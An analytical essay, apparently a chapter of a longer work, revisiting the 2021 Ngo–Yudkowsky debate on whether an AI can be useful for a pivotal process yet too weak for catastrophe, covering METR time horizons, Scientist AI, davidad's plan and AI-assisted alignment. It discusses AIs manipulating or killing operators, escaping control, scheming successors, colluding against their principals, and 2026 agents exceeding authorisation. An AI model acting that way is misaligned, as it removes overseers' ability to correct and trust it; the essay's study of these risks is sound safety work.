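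Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on his draft, wasn't convinced, because she thought predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Her objection seems especially strong for language models, because so much of the text they learn to predict describes people making plans, keeping secrets and persuading one another. An AI that can predict what a good negotiator will say next already has much of the skill needed to negotiate.

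Ngo also argued that training gives an AI only the traits it rewards. If an AI gains nothing from remembering last month, or from knowing that it is an AI in training, he would expect it to develop neither ability. He thought it would be very hard for an AI to develop a model of itself purely by accident. Yudkowsky answered that even if an AI doesn't need a model of itself to do science, developers might still build an AI that is close to having one and could easily develop it, especially if doing so helped even slightly with its work.

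He gave an example of an ability that extended beyond its training. As he remembered it, developers trained a language model called Transformer-XL to use about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text, then found it could use about 4,000. Neither man found a tenfold increase surprising, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him either. If the ability to keep track of work extended by the same factor, an AI trained only on eight-hour experiments might keep track of a project for 80 hours, or two working weeks. A hundredfold increase would give it 800 hours, or about five months of work. Using more text isn't the same as staying on task, so this only illustrates how little protection a limit on training might give.

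Most of the risk of catastrophe that Ngo saw came from AIs whose developers reward them for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He was less concerned about AIs that learn by predicting text or by doing well on limited tasks. He also thought the dangerous kind was a long way off, because real-world results take a long time to arrive and realistic enough simulations would be hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting the task could help, but he didn't think the difficulty of building simulations would delay developers for long, since it's usually easier to set a hard problem than to solve one.

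### Whether the danger is in the planner or the plan

Ngo described an AI that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and writes a plan for reaching the goal. It reasons about how to achieve things, but it isn't trying to achieve anything itself. He thought this distinguished it from an AI that pursues goals in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky conceded that such a system might be somewhat safer if anyone could build it. But he said its operators could turn the planner into an agent with one extra line of code, by describing the real world as the imaginary situation and connecting the output to something that acts. He argued that the danger came from how well the system planned, and that whether it "cared" about reality made little difference.

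Soares, who moderated the conversation, tried to clarify this by saying that a plan that works in the real world needs ways of getting back on course when it meets obstacles. The steps of a good plan, he wrote, all push in the same direction, like the light in a laser, instead of getting in each other's way. Suppose an AI writes a plan that would get inspectors into every data centre in the world even if governments, companies and armies tried to stop it. That plan should frighten anyone, whoever wrote it. The AI's operators also want the plan to overcome every obstacle except their own decision to call it off, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask of a plan.

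Ngo hoped that training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. His reply is especially strong for fast systems, because an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 50 years of a person's thinking in a year, and 1% of that is six months.

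Soares suspected that Ngo accepted most of this and disagreed only about whether saving the world takes such a plan. That seems the more important question for a pivotal process. If people decide on the strategy and ask an AI to design a monitoring chip, the design doesn't need to include a way of overcoming human resistance, but if they ask it how to make forty governments install the chip, a good answer would need one.

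### What ignorance can show

Much of the disagreement was about how to reason when nobody knows how intelligence works. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a watch. The second hand and the minute hand share a battery and a timing mechanism, but someone who can't see inside might think they move for unrelated reasons. He told Ngo that people who don't know what goes into proving a theorem will likewise underestimate how much it has in common with manipulating people.

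Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that both errors happen, so neither could settle the argument by pointing to the other's ignorance. Someone would have to describe the shared mechanism. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about what general intelligence takes but wouldn't publish them, because correct ones would help people build it. He may have good reasons for this, but nobody else can check the ideas. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much, and found his arguments about planning less convincing than expected. Even so, Ngo came away thinking that the risk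 from AI was higher than he had believed, partly because he had become less confident in governments.

People have a poor record of guessing which tasks take deep thought. Many expected Go to need much more of it than chess, and a few years earlier many had expected machine learning to be good at driving. AI beat a top Go player in 2016, while the last 0.1% of driving conditions remained unsolved for years. Some have also guessed that mathematics will turn out to need less deep thought than science. Given this record, the behaviour of actual systems is better evidence of which abilities come together than intuition is.

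### How the expectations of 2021 turned out

Ngo's imagined scientist, who works well for hours or days but loses track of the work after a week or a month, can be compared with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time.

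The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a larger set of tasks, which were about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

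Sixteen hours is two working days, so the best measured models of early 2026 were roughly at the level Ngo had given his scientist. Suppose a model is equally likely to make an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it has about an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task and less than a 0.1% chance of completing a month's work of 170 hours. METR doesn't assume a constant rate of failure, and its tasks are too short to show what happens over a month.

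But the limit kept moving. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 16 hours to a working week in about nine months and to a working month in about two years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the horizon may have been doubling every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would reach a working week in about five months and a working month in about fourteen.

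These figures are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. A 16-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes. METR also cautions that all the original tasks involved software or research. AI ability is known to vary greatly between kinds of task, so a model that can repair a large program won't necessarily manage a shop for a week.

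Ngo was right that an AI can know a great deal and still have little ability to carry out long tasks. GPT-4 could explain advanced physics in 2023 but failed half the time at software tasks that took an expert a few minutes. So for several years, AIs had understanding without much agency. The measured time horizons don't refute his claim that training could keep AIs that way, because companies weren't trying to do so. Customers will pay more for an AI that can finish a long job, so developers have good reason to train for it.

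The reasons for the growth give Yudkowsky some support. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes it mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and use of tools, all of which are useful beyond software. Carl Shulman had pointed out in a comment on Ngo's draft that a lower error rate at each step could greatly improve programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is about 90%. So a modest improvement in reliability at each step could turn an AI that usually fails at long plans, whether useful or harmful, into one that usually succeeds.

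Yudkowsky's doubts that AI could do science are harder to judge as right or wrong. In their conversation about scientific reasoning, he and Ngo discussed whether AI could produce sound scientific papers from many shallow patterns. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't, and largely doubted that a GPT-5 with the same design would. He also considered whether people could achieve it by any method within five years, or by about the end of 2026. He couldn't rule out an AI scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought it would be surprising.

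Mythos Preview's results in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggest that AI can do at least part of a scientist's thinking. But Anthropic made the model, and the comparison concerns AI research, where a computer can often run the experiment. Stronger results still wouldn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because he said an AI that could do science would probably have gone beyond "safe shallowness". To test that, researchers would have to find out what else the AI could do, and how it did it.

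The leading AI systems of 2026 were general models rather than narrowly trained ones. Companies trained them on vast amounts of text and then on tasks such as coding, and they became strong at coding, mathematics and hacking together. In 2021 Yudkowsky was willing to imagine an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before anything dangerous happened. A specialised prover might do that without being able to break into a computer, but a general model that was good enough at mathematics would probably be good at hacking too.

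Hacking fits the example of the cars almost exactly. Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the programmer plans to repair it or exploit it. But although a model's abilities grew together, one may not have produced the others. Developers may have trained the model on each, or made it larger, which would improve many skills at once. A better experiment would be to train two similar models, one with coding tasks and one without, exclude security problems from both models' training, and compare how well they hack.

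Ability also grew unevenly, which supports Ngo's view. If one general skill explained everything, models should have surpassed most drivers and shopkeepers at about the same time as most programmers. METR's caution about other kinds of task suggests that practice in a particular field still matters a great deal. So an AI's excellence at reading shipping records may be weak evidence that it can design a virus, though it would be stronger evidence that it can forge shipping records.

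There is less evidence about what AI systems are disposed to do. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that useful systems would only answer questions and pursue no goals. This doesn't show that the agents wanted power, because an agent can exceed its instructions simply by pursuing its task too single-mindedly, like an employee who gets past a locked door to meet a deadline. Operators would want to prevent such behaviour whatever the motive.

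The danger of training an AI for a job in a pivotal process depends largely on how close the useful skill is to a harmful one. Hardening the world's software is among the most dangerous jobs, because attackers could exploit the same weaknesses the AI must find. Comparing a data centre's electricity bills with its declared computing is among the safest. An AI that learned only to do that could at most help someone fake the bills, and inspectors could still measure the heat coming off the roof.

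## Whether an AI can be useful enough and still safe

The *safe useful range* covers the levels and kinds of ability at which an AI can do the needed work but is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it is misaligned. An AI that only compares electricity bills is safe but may not help enough, while one that designs self-copying machines is unsafe even if it can do the work.

Suppose for now that a single number could measure ability. Let *u* be the lowest level at which an AI can do the needed work, and *d* the lowest level at which it could cause a catastrophe. The range in which an AI is both useful and safe runs from *u* up to *d*, so it exists only if *u* is below *d*. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that *u* is never below *d*.

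Gradual progress in AI doesn't guarantee a stage at which AI is strong enough to help but too weak to kill, though people sometimes argue that it does. AI that improves gradually passes through every level of capability on the way up, but it could still reach *d*, the level at which it could kill, before *u*, the level at which it could help. In the same way, a slowly rising river floods a village before it turns the mill wheel if the village is lower than the wheel.

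The speed of progress does affect how long a range lasts. Suppose *d* is eight times *u*, so ability must double three times to go from *u* to *d*. The range lasts twelve months if ability doubles every four months, and three years if it doubles every twelve. An 18-month AI-assisted project to design and install monitoring chips would finish too late at the faster pace and with time to spare at the slower one.

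If *d* is instead half of *u*, there is no range at either speed, because dangerous AI arrives before useful AI, by four months at the faster pace and by a year at the slower one. Slower progress can therefore lengthen an existing range, but it can't create one. Anyone who wants a slowdown so that people can use AI safely is assuming that *u* is below *d*.

People may be able to create a range by changing the world instead of the AI. If governments open their data centres to inspectors, *u* falls, because the AI only has to read records instead of finding hidden buildings. If companies repair their software, *d* rises, because an AI needs more skill to break in. A slowdown would give people time to do this work.

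The range also closes for everyone once any developer builds a model above *d*. Even a laboratory that kept its own model safely below *d* for twenty years would have to finish the useful work before a careless rival passed that level.

Nobody can put real numbers into this calculation, because there is no agreed scale for danger. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks, and a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Developers also can't find *d* by making an AI stronger until it causes a catastrophe. So people who call the range wide or empty are relying on their judgement about particular tasks.

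### Uneven abilities

A single capability score also hides differences between skills that might allow an AI to be both useful enough and safe. Suppose we score AIs from 0 to 10 on engineering, hacking and persuasion. Designing a secure chip takes 8 in engineering, while causing a catastrophe takes at least 7 in all three. An AI that scores 9 in engineering and 3 in the other two could design the chip but not cause the catastrophe, while one that scores 7 in all three could cause the catastrophe but not design the chip.

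This example is too optimistic because there may be many ways to cause a catastrophe. If a score of 9 in hacking were enough by itself, a safe AI would have to be weak at hacking too. Other people or AIs can also supply the abilities an AI lacks. An AI that can design chips but can't persuade anyone might work for a person who can.

AI systems are uneven even within one subject. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that research mathematics takes many different skills. He asks whether AI speeds up research if it helps people find a result in a paper but doesn't help them come up with a good idea. This unevenness is mostly an accident of training, and it can just as easily make a system good at dangerous tasks as at useful ones. Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computers, which is one of the least desirable skills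 for a safe assistant to have.

Several researchers have proposed designs that deliberately deny an AI something it would need to cause a catastrophe but doesn't need for the useful work.

### Withholding knowledge of the world

A theorem prover works only on symbols, so it could do its job without any information that people exist. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that if a pivotal act required only proofs, and nobody had to explain the theorems to people, it would become the obvious line of research. But he didn't know how to build even that prover without killing everybody.

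A 2022 forum post, *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, tried to find a pivotal act that people could carry out with the help of a theorem-proving AI. The AI's owners would use it in finance, materials science and other fields to earn $100 billion or more, then set up an intelligence agency to look for dangerous AI research. The post puts the annual budget of America's National Security Agency at $10 billion, so $100 billion would pay for an agency of that size for ten years. The new agency would win support for an international ban and eventually become responsible for it.

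A commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The post's author agreed, and accepted that a very rich backer could start the agency without waiting for the AI. So the prover mostly helps raise money, while the hardest part is getting governments to accept a ban. The author admitted they had thought much less about that part.

The post also suggests that the prover could break codes and find unknown flaws in software. These abilities would give the agency more than financial help, but they would also make the prover dangerous to anyone its owners chose to attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 running Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that the model found some. Modern cryptography is largely mathematics, so developers can't rule out that a superb prover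 could help break it.

A superhuman specialist in one engineering field would need to know more about the world, but only about one part of it. Developers might teach it how molecules fit together but nothing about people, politics or computer networks. Its claimed pivotal use is designing something like the machines that melt GPUs.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if humanity survived, he hoped it would be by having a superintelligence work only on engineering nanosystems. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less so than having it write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. He expected the first workable alignment method to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need, and 2% letting it think about one dangerous subject without devising a strategy there that killed everyone.

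That 2% is the strongest objection to the specialist. An AI can design something that kills people without understanding people, and engineers might be unable to tell a harmless design from a deadly one. Melting GPUs also takes knowledge from outside the field, since the machines have to find the GPUs.

Testing might make the specialist safer. A reader of *The Open Agency Model*, a 2023 essay by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, argued that engineers would have to build and test the smallest parts of such machines before larger ones. If so, experiments would supply much of the knowledge, the AI could be less intelligent, and people could inspect each part. The work would also take longer, and the range might close before the engineers finished.

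### Withholding goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving an AI as much knowledge as possible but no goals. This "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without trying to bring about any outcome. It could know a great deal about how people lie without having a reason to lie itself.

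They suggest using the AI to speed up science, check the actions that other AIs propose, and help build more intelligent AIs safely. In a pivotal process, inspectors could ask it how likely it is that a warehouse with an unusually large power supply contains hidden AI chips.

Keeping such a system free of goals is the hard part. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on two features of its training:

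- **The training data separate what people say from what is true.** If a factory's owner writes that the factory is empty, the record says that the owner wrote this. Whether it really is empty remains an open question. The system should therefore learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them, along with their drives.
- **The effects of its answers never count as success or failure in training.** Suppose developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true. It might learn to predict bank failures, because a trusted prediction can start a panic that makes the bank fail. A system that learns only from a fixed set of data gets no such reward.

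Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. To cause serious harm, the system would have to underestimate danger on many related questions in a coordinated way, and very few possible systems do that. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous system is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among those that do about equally well in training, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share.

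As an illustration, if one system in a billion were dangerous and training could make such systems at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of training a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both quantities to be small, and the guarantee is no stronger than those reasons. They list what the method of labelling the data must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method. They also acknowledge that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which nobody could check by questioning it.

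The strongest objection is that people can add goals back to an AI built without them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate program that would receive a goal, make a plan and propose actions, such as installing a software patch. The Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and the program could go ahead only if they stayed within set safety limits. But someone who stole the system could remove the limits, have another program write 10,000 plans for an attack, and ask the Scientist AI which was most likely to succeed.

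Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the system. So even if the design works perfectly, it removes the AI's disposition to cause a catastrophe but leaves much of its ability to cause one. The design is therefore better described as a way to align a powerful AI than as a way to keep one below *d*. That could be very valuable, but everyone would still depend on the good intentions of whoever controlled the AI.

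### Proof before action

The researcher known as davidad would let an AI act in the world, but only on strategies that had passed a mathematical check. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain his plan, which aims directly at ending the acute risk period:

1. AIs close to AGI help people write a simulation of the world in a formal language, and people check it line by line.
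2. People specify what must not happen, such as an increase in anyone's risk of dying, and describe the pivotal process they want.
3. An AI learns a strategy inside the simulation, and software tries to prove that the strategy stays within the limits.
4. The AI carries out the strategy through narrow agents that each do one small task and have to stop at a deadline.

The plan excludes any strategy that nobody has proved safe, and it limits how long the AIs can run. The main AI might run for a week and a narrow agent for a minute, and training would penalise them for continuing past their deadlines.

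People wouldn't have to define everything they value. Davidad points out that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. The simulation would also include competing scientific theories, and the software would judge a strategy by whichever theory predicts the worst result. If a strategy had a 1% chance of causing harm according to one theory and a 20% chance according to another, the software would use the 20%.

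But a proof about a simulation applies to the real world only if the simulation includes everything that matters. Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of nature and human society it would have to include. They also say that automatic proofs about AI agents had so far worked only in simple environments. Davidad, however, believes the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

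The strongest objection is about timing. The plan needs AIs that are already close to AGI, and Kolly and Segerie think the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on. An AI that can help simulate the world may already be above *d*. And if the laboratories could agree to stop, that agreement would already achieve much of what people wanted the AI for.

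Drexler, who partly inspired the name of Davidad's Open Agency Architecture, suggests a simpler precaution of dividing the work among AIs. Some would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out small parts of whichever plan people chose, so no AI could both devise a plan and complete it alone. One reader objected that the arrangement could still go wrong even if each AI mostly behaved well, because they might all gain from a larger budget, for example. Drexler accepts that keeping dangerous agents out of the world may take more human coordination than people can easily achieve.

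### Mathematics as a test case

Events have tested the theorem prover more than the other designs. By late 2026, AI systems were apparently proving important theorems in large numbers, though in 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that an AI could prove such theorems before it could do anything catastrophic.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

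OpenAI also tried unsolved problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

In October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of heavy computing each.

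Many of the results remained unverified. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

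In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He posted the proof in Lean but admitted that he didn't yet fully understand it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it.

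If the proof holds up, it fits what Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021, that AI could plausibly get further in proving theorems than in most other work before it became able to take over the world. But Claude is a general model that also writes software and knows a lot about people. The 2026 results therefore show that AI can become very good at mathematics before a catastrophe happens, but not that anyone has built a theorem prover without dangerous abilities.

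### Whether any theorem would be enough

Proving a theorem doesn't stop anyone from building an AI. In Yudkowsky's example, aliens provide safety in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture. Without aliens, people have to find a way to use the proof to make themselves safe.

None of the theorems announced in 2026 gives them an obvious way to do that. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the proof in November. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called it a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

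OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would limit how quickly any algorithm can solve certain problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company said the disproof reopened questions about how fast computers could solve these problems. If faster algorithms follow, they could help people who build dangerous AI as much as people who inspect data centres.

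Theorems about AI itself seem more promising. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) collects open problems for mathematicians. One group of problems concerns programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Two such programs might both gain from cooperating, although each would gain even more by cheating a partner that cooperated. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

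Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. And as long as the system proves only truths about these programs, nobody can trick FairBot into cooperating with a program that defects.

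This might one day help AIs that represent rival governments to keep an agreement. But governments don't have source code that others can read, and Levine warns that AIs could use the same openness to collude against the people they work for. No one knows how long the proofs would have to be for practical programs.

People would most like a theorem showing that a particular design for a superintelligence is safe, but proving it would first require a definition of "safe". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician's view that many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantively mathematical. Levine agrees only in part, because what AI ought to do and who should decide are questions of ethics and politics. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant said that many of the mathematical problems were either badly defined or too hard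 to make progress on.

A better prover might solve the hard problems, but not the badly defined ones. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the right one. Mismatches arise easily, as when a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version still contains a solution to the problem, but a mismatch in a proof about a superintelligence might be fatal. For example, people might prove that it never harms anyone, using a definition of harm that doesn't include locking everyone indoors.

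Yudkowsky wanted a theorem that nobody would have to explain to people, and AI now seems able to prove things that nobody fully understands. The remaining work is understanding what the theorem states, which is harder to delegate to an AI that has no information about the world.

An AI that searches for mathematical proofs could help with a pivotal process. For example, two rival governments might use a sealed machine to check their secret records for treaty violations. The AI could look for a proof that the machine's software reveals only whether each government has kept to the treaty. Each government could then check the proof with its own proof checker, without having to trust the AI. People who understand treaties and machines would still have to agree on what the software must do and inspect the hardware, which the proof wouldn't cover, but the AI wouldn't have to know about either subject.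 This kind of work is a good candidate for being both useful and safe, although it wouldn't end the acute risk period by itself.

### The least dangerous task that is enough

Nobody knows where *d* is, so people can't stay below it by measuring how close they are. Yudkowsky's fallback is to look for the least dangerous task that would be enough and make the AI no more capable than that task requires. He told Ngo that developers could set a limit on something internal, such as how much the AI can attend to at once, and raise the limit slowly until the AI solves the problem.

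This works best when people can tell that an AI has reached *u*. If they want an AI to find forged shipping records, they can test it on a thousand records, including some they forged themselves, and stop improving it once it finds enough of the forgeries. Even without knowing where *d* is, they can see that a weaker AI is less likely to have reached it.

Small steps also limit how far developers can overshoot. If each new version is twice as capable as the last, the first version that can do the job might be almost twice as capable as needed. If each is only 10% more capable, the excess is less than 10%. When *d* is 1.5 times *u*, doubling might take developers from below *u* to above *d* in one step, while steps of 10% would let them stop before reaching *d*.

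Even so, the limits can fail. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI with a short memory could still learn about the past if anything it reads now depends on what happened earlier, such as notes it left for itself in files it edited. Developers can also test an AI on forged records repeatedly, but they can't rehearse a single pivotal act to find out whether the AI is capable enough.

The choice of task matters more than any setting. If inspectors can catch cheats by comparing electricity bills with declared computing, they have no reason to use an AI that also reads everyone's messages. If the bills aren't enough, they can add an AI that reads maintenance logs before considering one that devises surprise tests. They should stop at the first combination that works, even if a stronger AI would be cheaper or faster.

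Competition makes this discipline hard to keep. A company that stops at *u* loses customers to rivals that don't, and those rivals may pass *d* before the inspectors finish their work. If even the least dangerous task that would be enough requires an AI above *d*, raising its ability carefully won't help. People would then have to align the AI before using it, or find a way to do without it.

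## Using AI to solve the alignment problem

The most common reply to the dilemma is to use AI systems that aren't yet dangerous to work out how to align later systems that will be. Researchers call this AI-assisted alignment research, or bootstrapping. If it works, people don't have to choose between a weak AI that can't end the acute risk period and a strong one that might kill them, because the weak one helps make the strong one safe.

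AI companies are relying on AI to help solve the alignment problem. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, they have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the underlying fear as humanity getting "left in the dust".

### How the plan would work

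Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, set out a version of the plan before criticising it. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute. In their version, developers build a series of AIs, each stronger than the last:

1. People build a modest research AI, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
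2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align a somewhat stronger system, Agent 1.
3. People check the research and combine it into an overall estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming.
4. If the risk is low enough, they put Agent 1 to work on Agent 2, and so on, handing over more of the research each time.

The first step requires people to make a modest system trustworthy by themselves. The second requires Agent 0 to be good enough at research to solve the problems that its successor raises, which is more likely if the successor is only slightly stronger. The third requires people to tell good research from bad. The fourth requires methods that passed every test to keep working once Agent 1 is in use, and nobody else to build a dangerous AI in the meantime.

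Smaller steps make each round easier but require more rounds. Suppose superintelligence is 64 times as capable as Agent 0 on some imaginary scale. Developers need six rounds if they double the AI's capability each time, and 44 if they raise it by 10%. If every round has a 1% chance of going wrong without anyone noticing, all six succeed about 94% of the time, but all 44 succeed only about 64% of the time. The 10% steps are as safe overall only if each has at most about a 0.14% chance of failing.

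Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, defended the plan in two 2025 essays. *AI for AI safety* argues for using the labour of the most advanced AIs to improve safety. The second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, applies this to alignment. The first goal is to build an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. People could still supervise such an AI and step in when they saw a problem.

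An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build an MVP and then use it to help. People might also be able to build an MVP even if they could never build an aligned superintelligence unaided.

It is hard to dispute that building the MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, but it could still be too hard. Carlsmith acknowledges that most of the difficulty might lie in building the MVP, though he doubts it. He also notes that an AI as good as the best people would add only speed, in which case experiments and human decisions would still limit how much time it saved.

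He thinks speed matters because AI will also accelerate capabilities research. If automated researchers improve capabilities while alignment research depends on a few slow human experts, alignment will fall behind. He calls this a recipe for disaster unless developers hold back or alignment turns out to need little work.

### Ngo's proposal and Yudkowsky's answer

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this plan at the start of their 2021 conversation. Ngo said he was less pessimistic partly because AIs would eventually do most of the work. After Yudkowsky explained why he thought the world needed a pivotal act, Ngo proposed that an AI could perform one by making progress on alignment faster than people can.

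Yudkowsky argued that using an AI to solve alignment would require the AI to be extremely well aligned and to work in an extremely dangerous domain. He thought anyone who could do this safely would be more sensible to first carry out a different pivotal act that required less alignment. He considered solving alignment more dangerous than engineering nanosystems because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology.

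Ngo asked whether the danger was that people would find such work hard to oversee. He had thought the work was fairly safe because the AI would be solving intellectual problems instead of trying to achieve something in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output affects the world, however the task is described in the code comments. He said intellectual problems become dangerous when solving them requires a powerful mind and they concern a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

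In alignment research, the abilities that make an AI helpful seem to be ones it could also use to cause harm. An AI that understands why reviewers overlook flaws in a safety argument could warn them about those flaws or write an argument that hides one. An AI that can design a better training method for its successor could also use that method to give the successor goals of its own.

Ngo still thought that even if enough intelligence eventually leads an AI to pursue goals in the world, that level was probably well above human intelligence, so people could build AIs that helped them solve alignment before they built any that decided to take over. Yudkowsky had accepted that a shallow system might prove a difficult theorem safely, but he denied that such work overlapped significantly with helping to solve alignment. When Ngo later wrote about AIs that only answer questions, Yudkowsky asked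 which restricted set of questions could save the world without requiring an AI whose abilities would spread dangerously. Questions about alignment are an obvious candidate, but they range from the mathematics of training to how people can be fooled, so they may be too broad.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, defended bootstrapping in a comment on the conversation. She said that she and Yudkowsky both thought people could usefully work on alignment, but neither thought people could do so on carrying out a pivotal act directly. She concluded that there must be some range of ability in which an AI could do superhuman alignment research but not carry out a pivotal act. She allowed that the range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly.

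Kosoy's argument is a good reason to think that alignment research takes less ability than a direct pivotal act, but that doesn't make it safe to have an AI do the research. Causing a catastrophe may also take less ability than a pivotal act, since it is easier to wreck the world than to protect it from everyone who builds an AI later. An AI could also be better than humans at alignment research and still not be good enough. If the best human team has a 1% chance of solving alignment in ten years, an AI with a 2% chance is twice as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail.

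Carlsmith gives a different reason to expect useful AI before a catastrophe. He thinks any AI that could escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, not least because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself to make sure that any stronger successor it built shared its goals. So somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before losing control.

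This is plausible for an AI that outwits people in every area, but less convincing for one with uneven abilities, like current systems. An AI that is superb at hacking might seize enough computers to cause a catastrophe without being much good at alignment research, and could leave the problem of aligning its successors for later. Even when an AI can do the research, people still have to get it to do so honestly.

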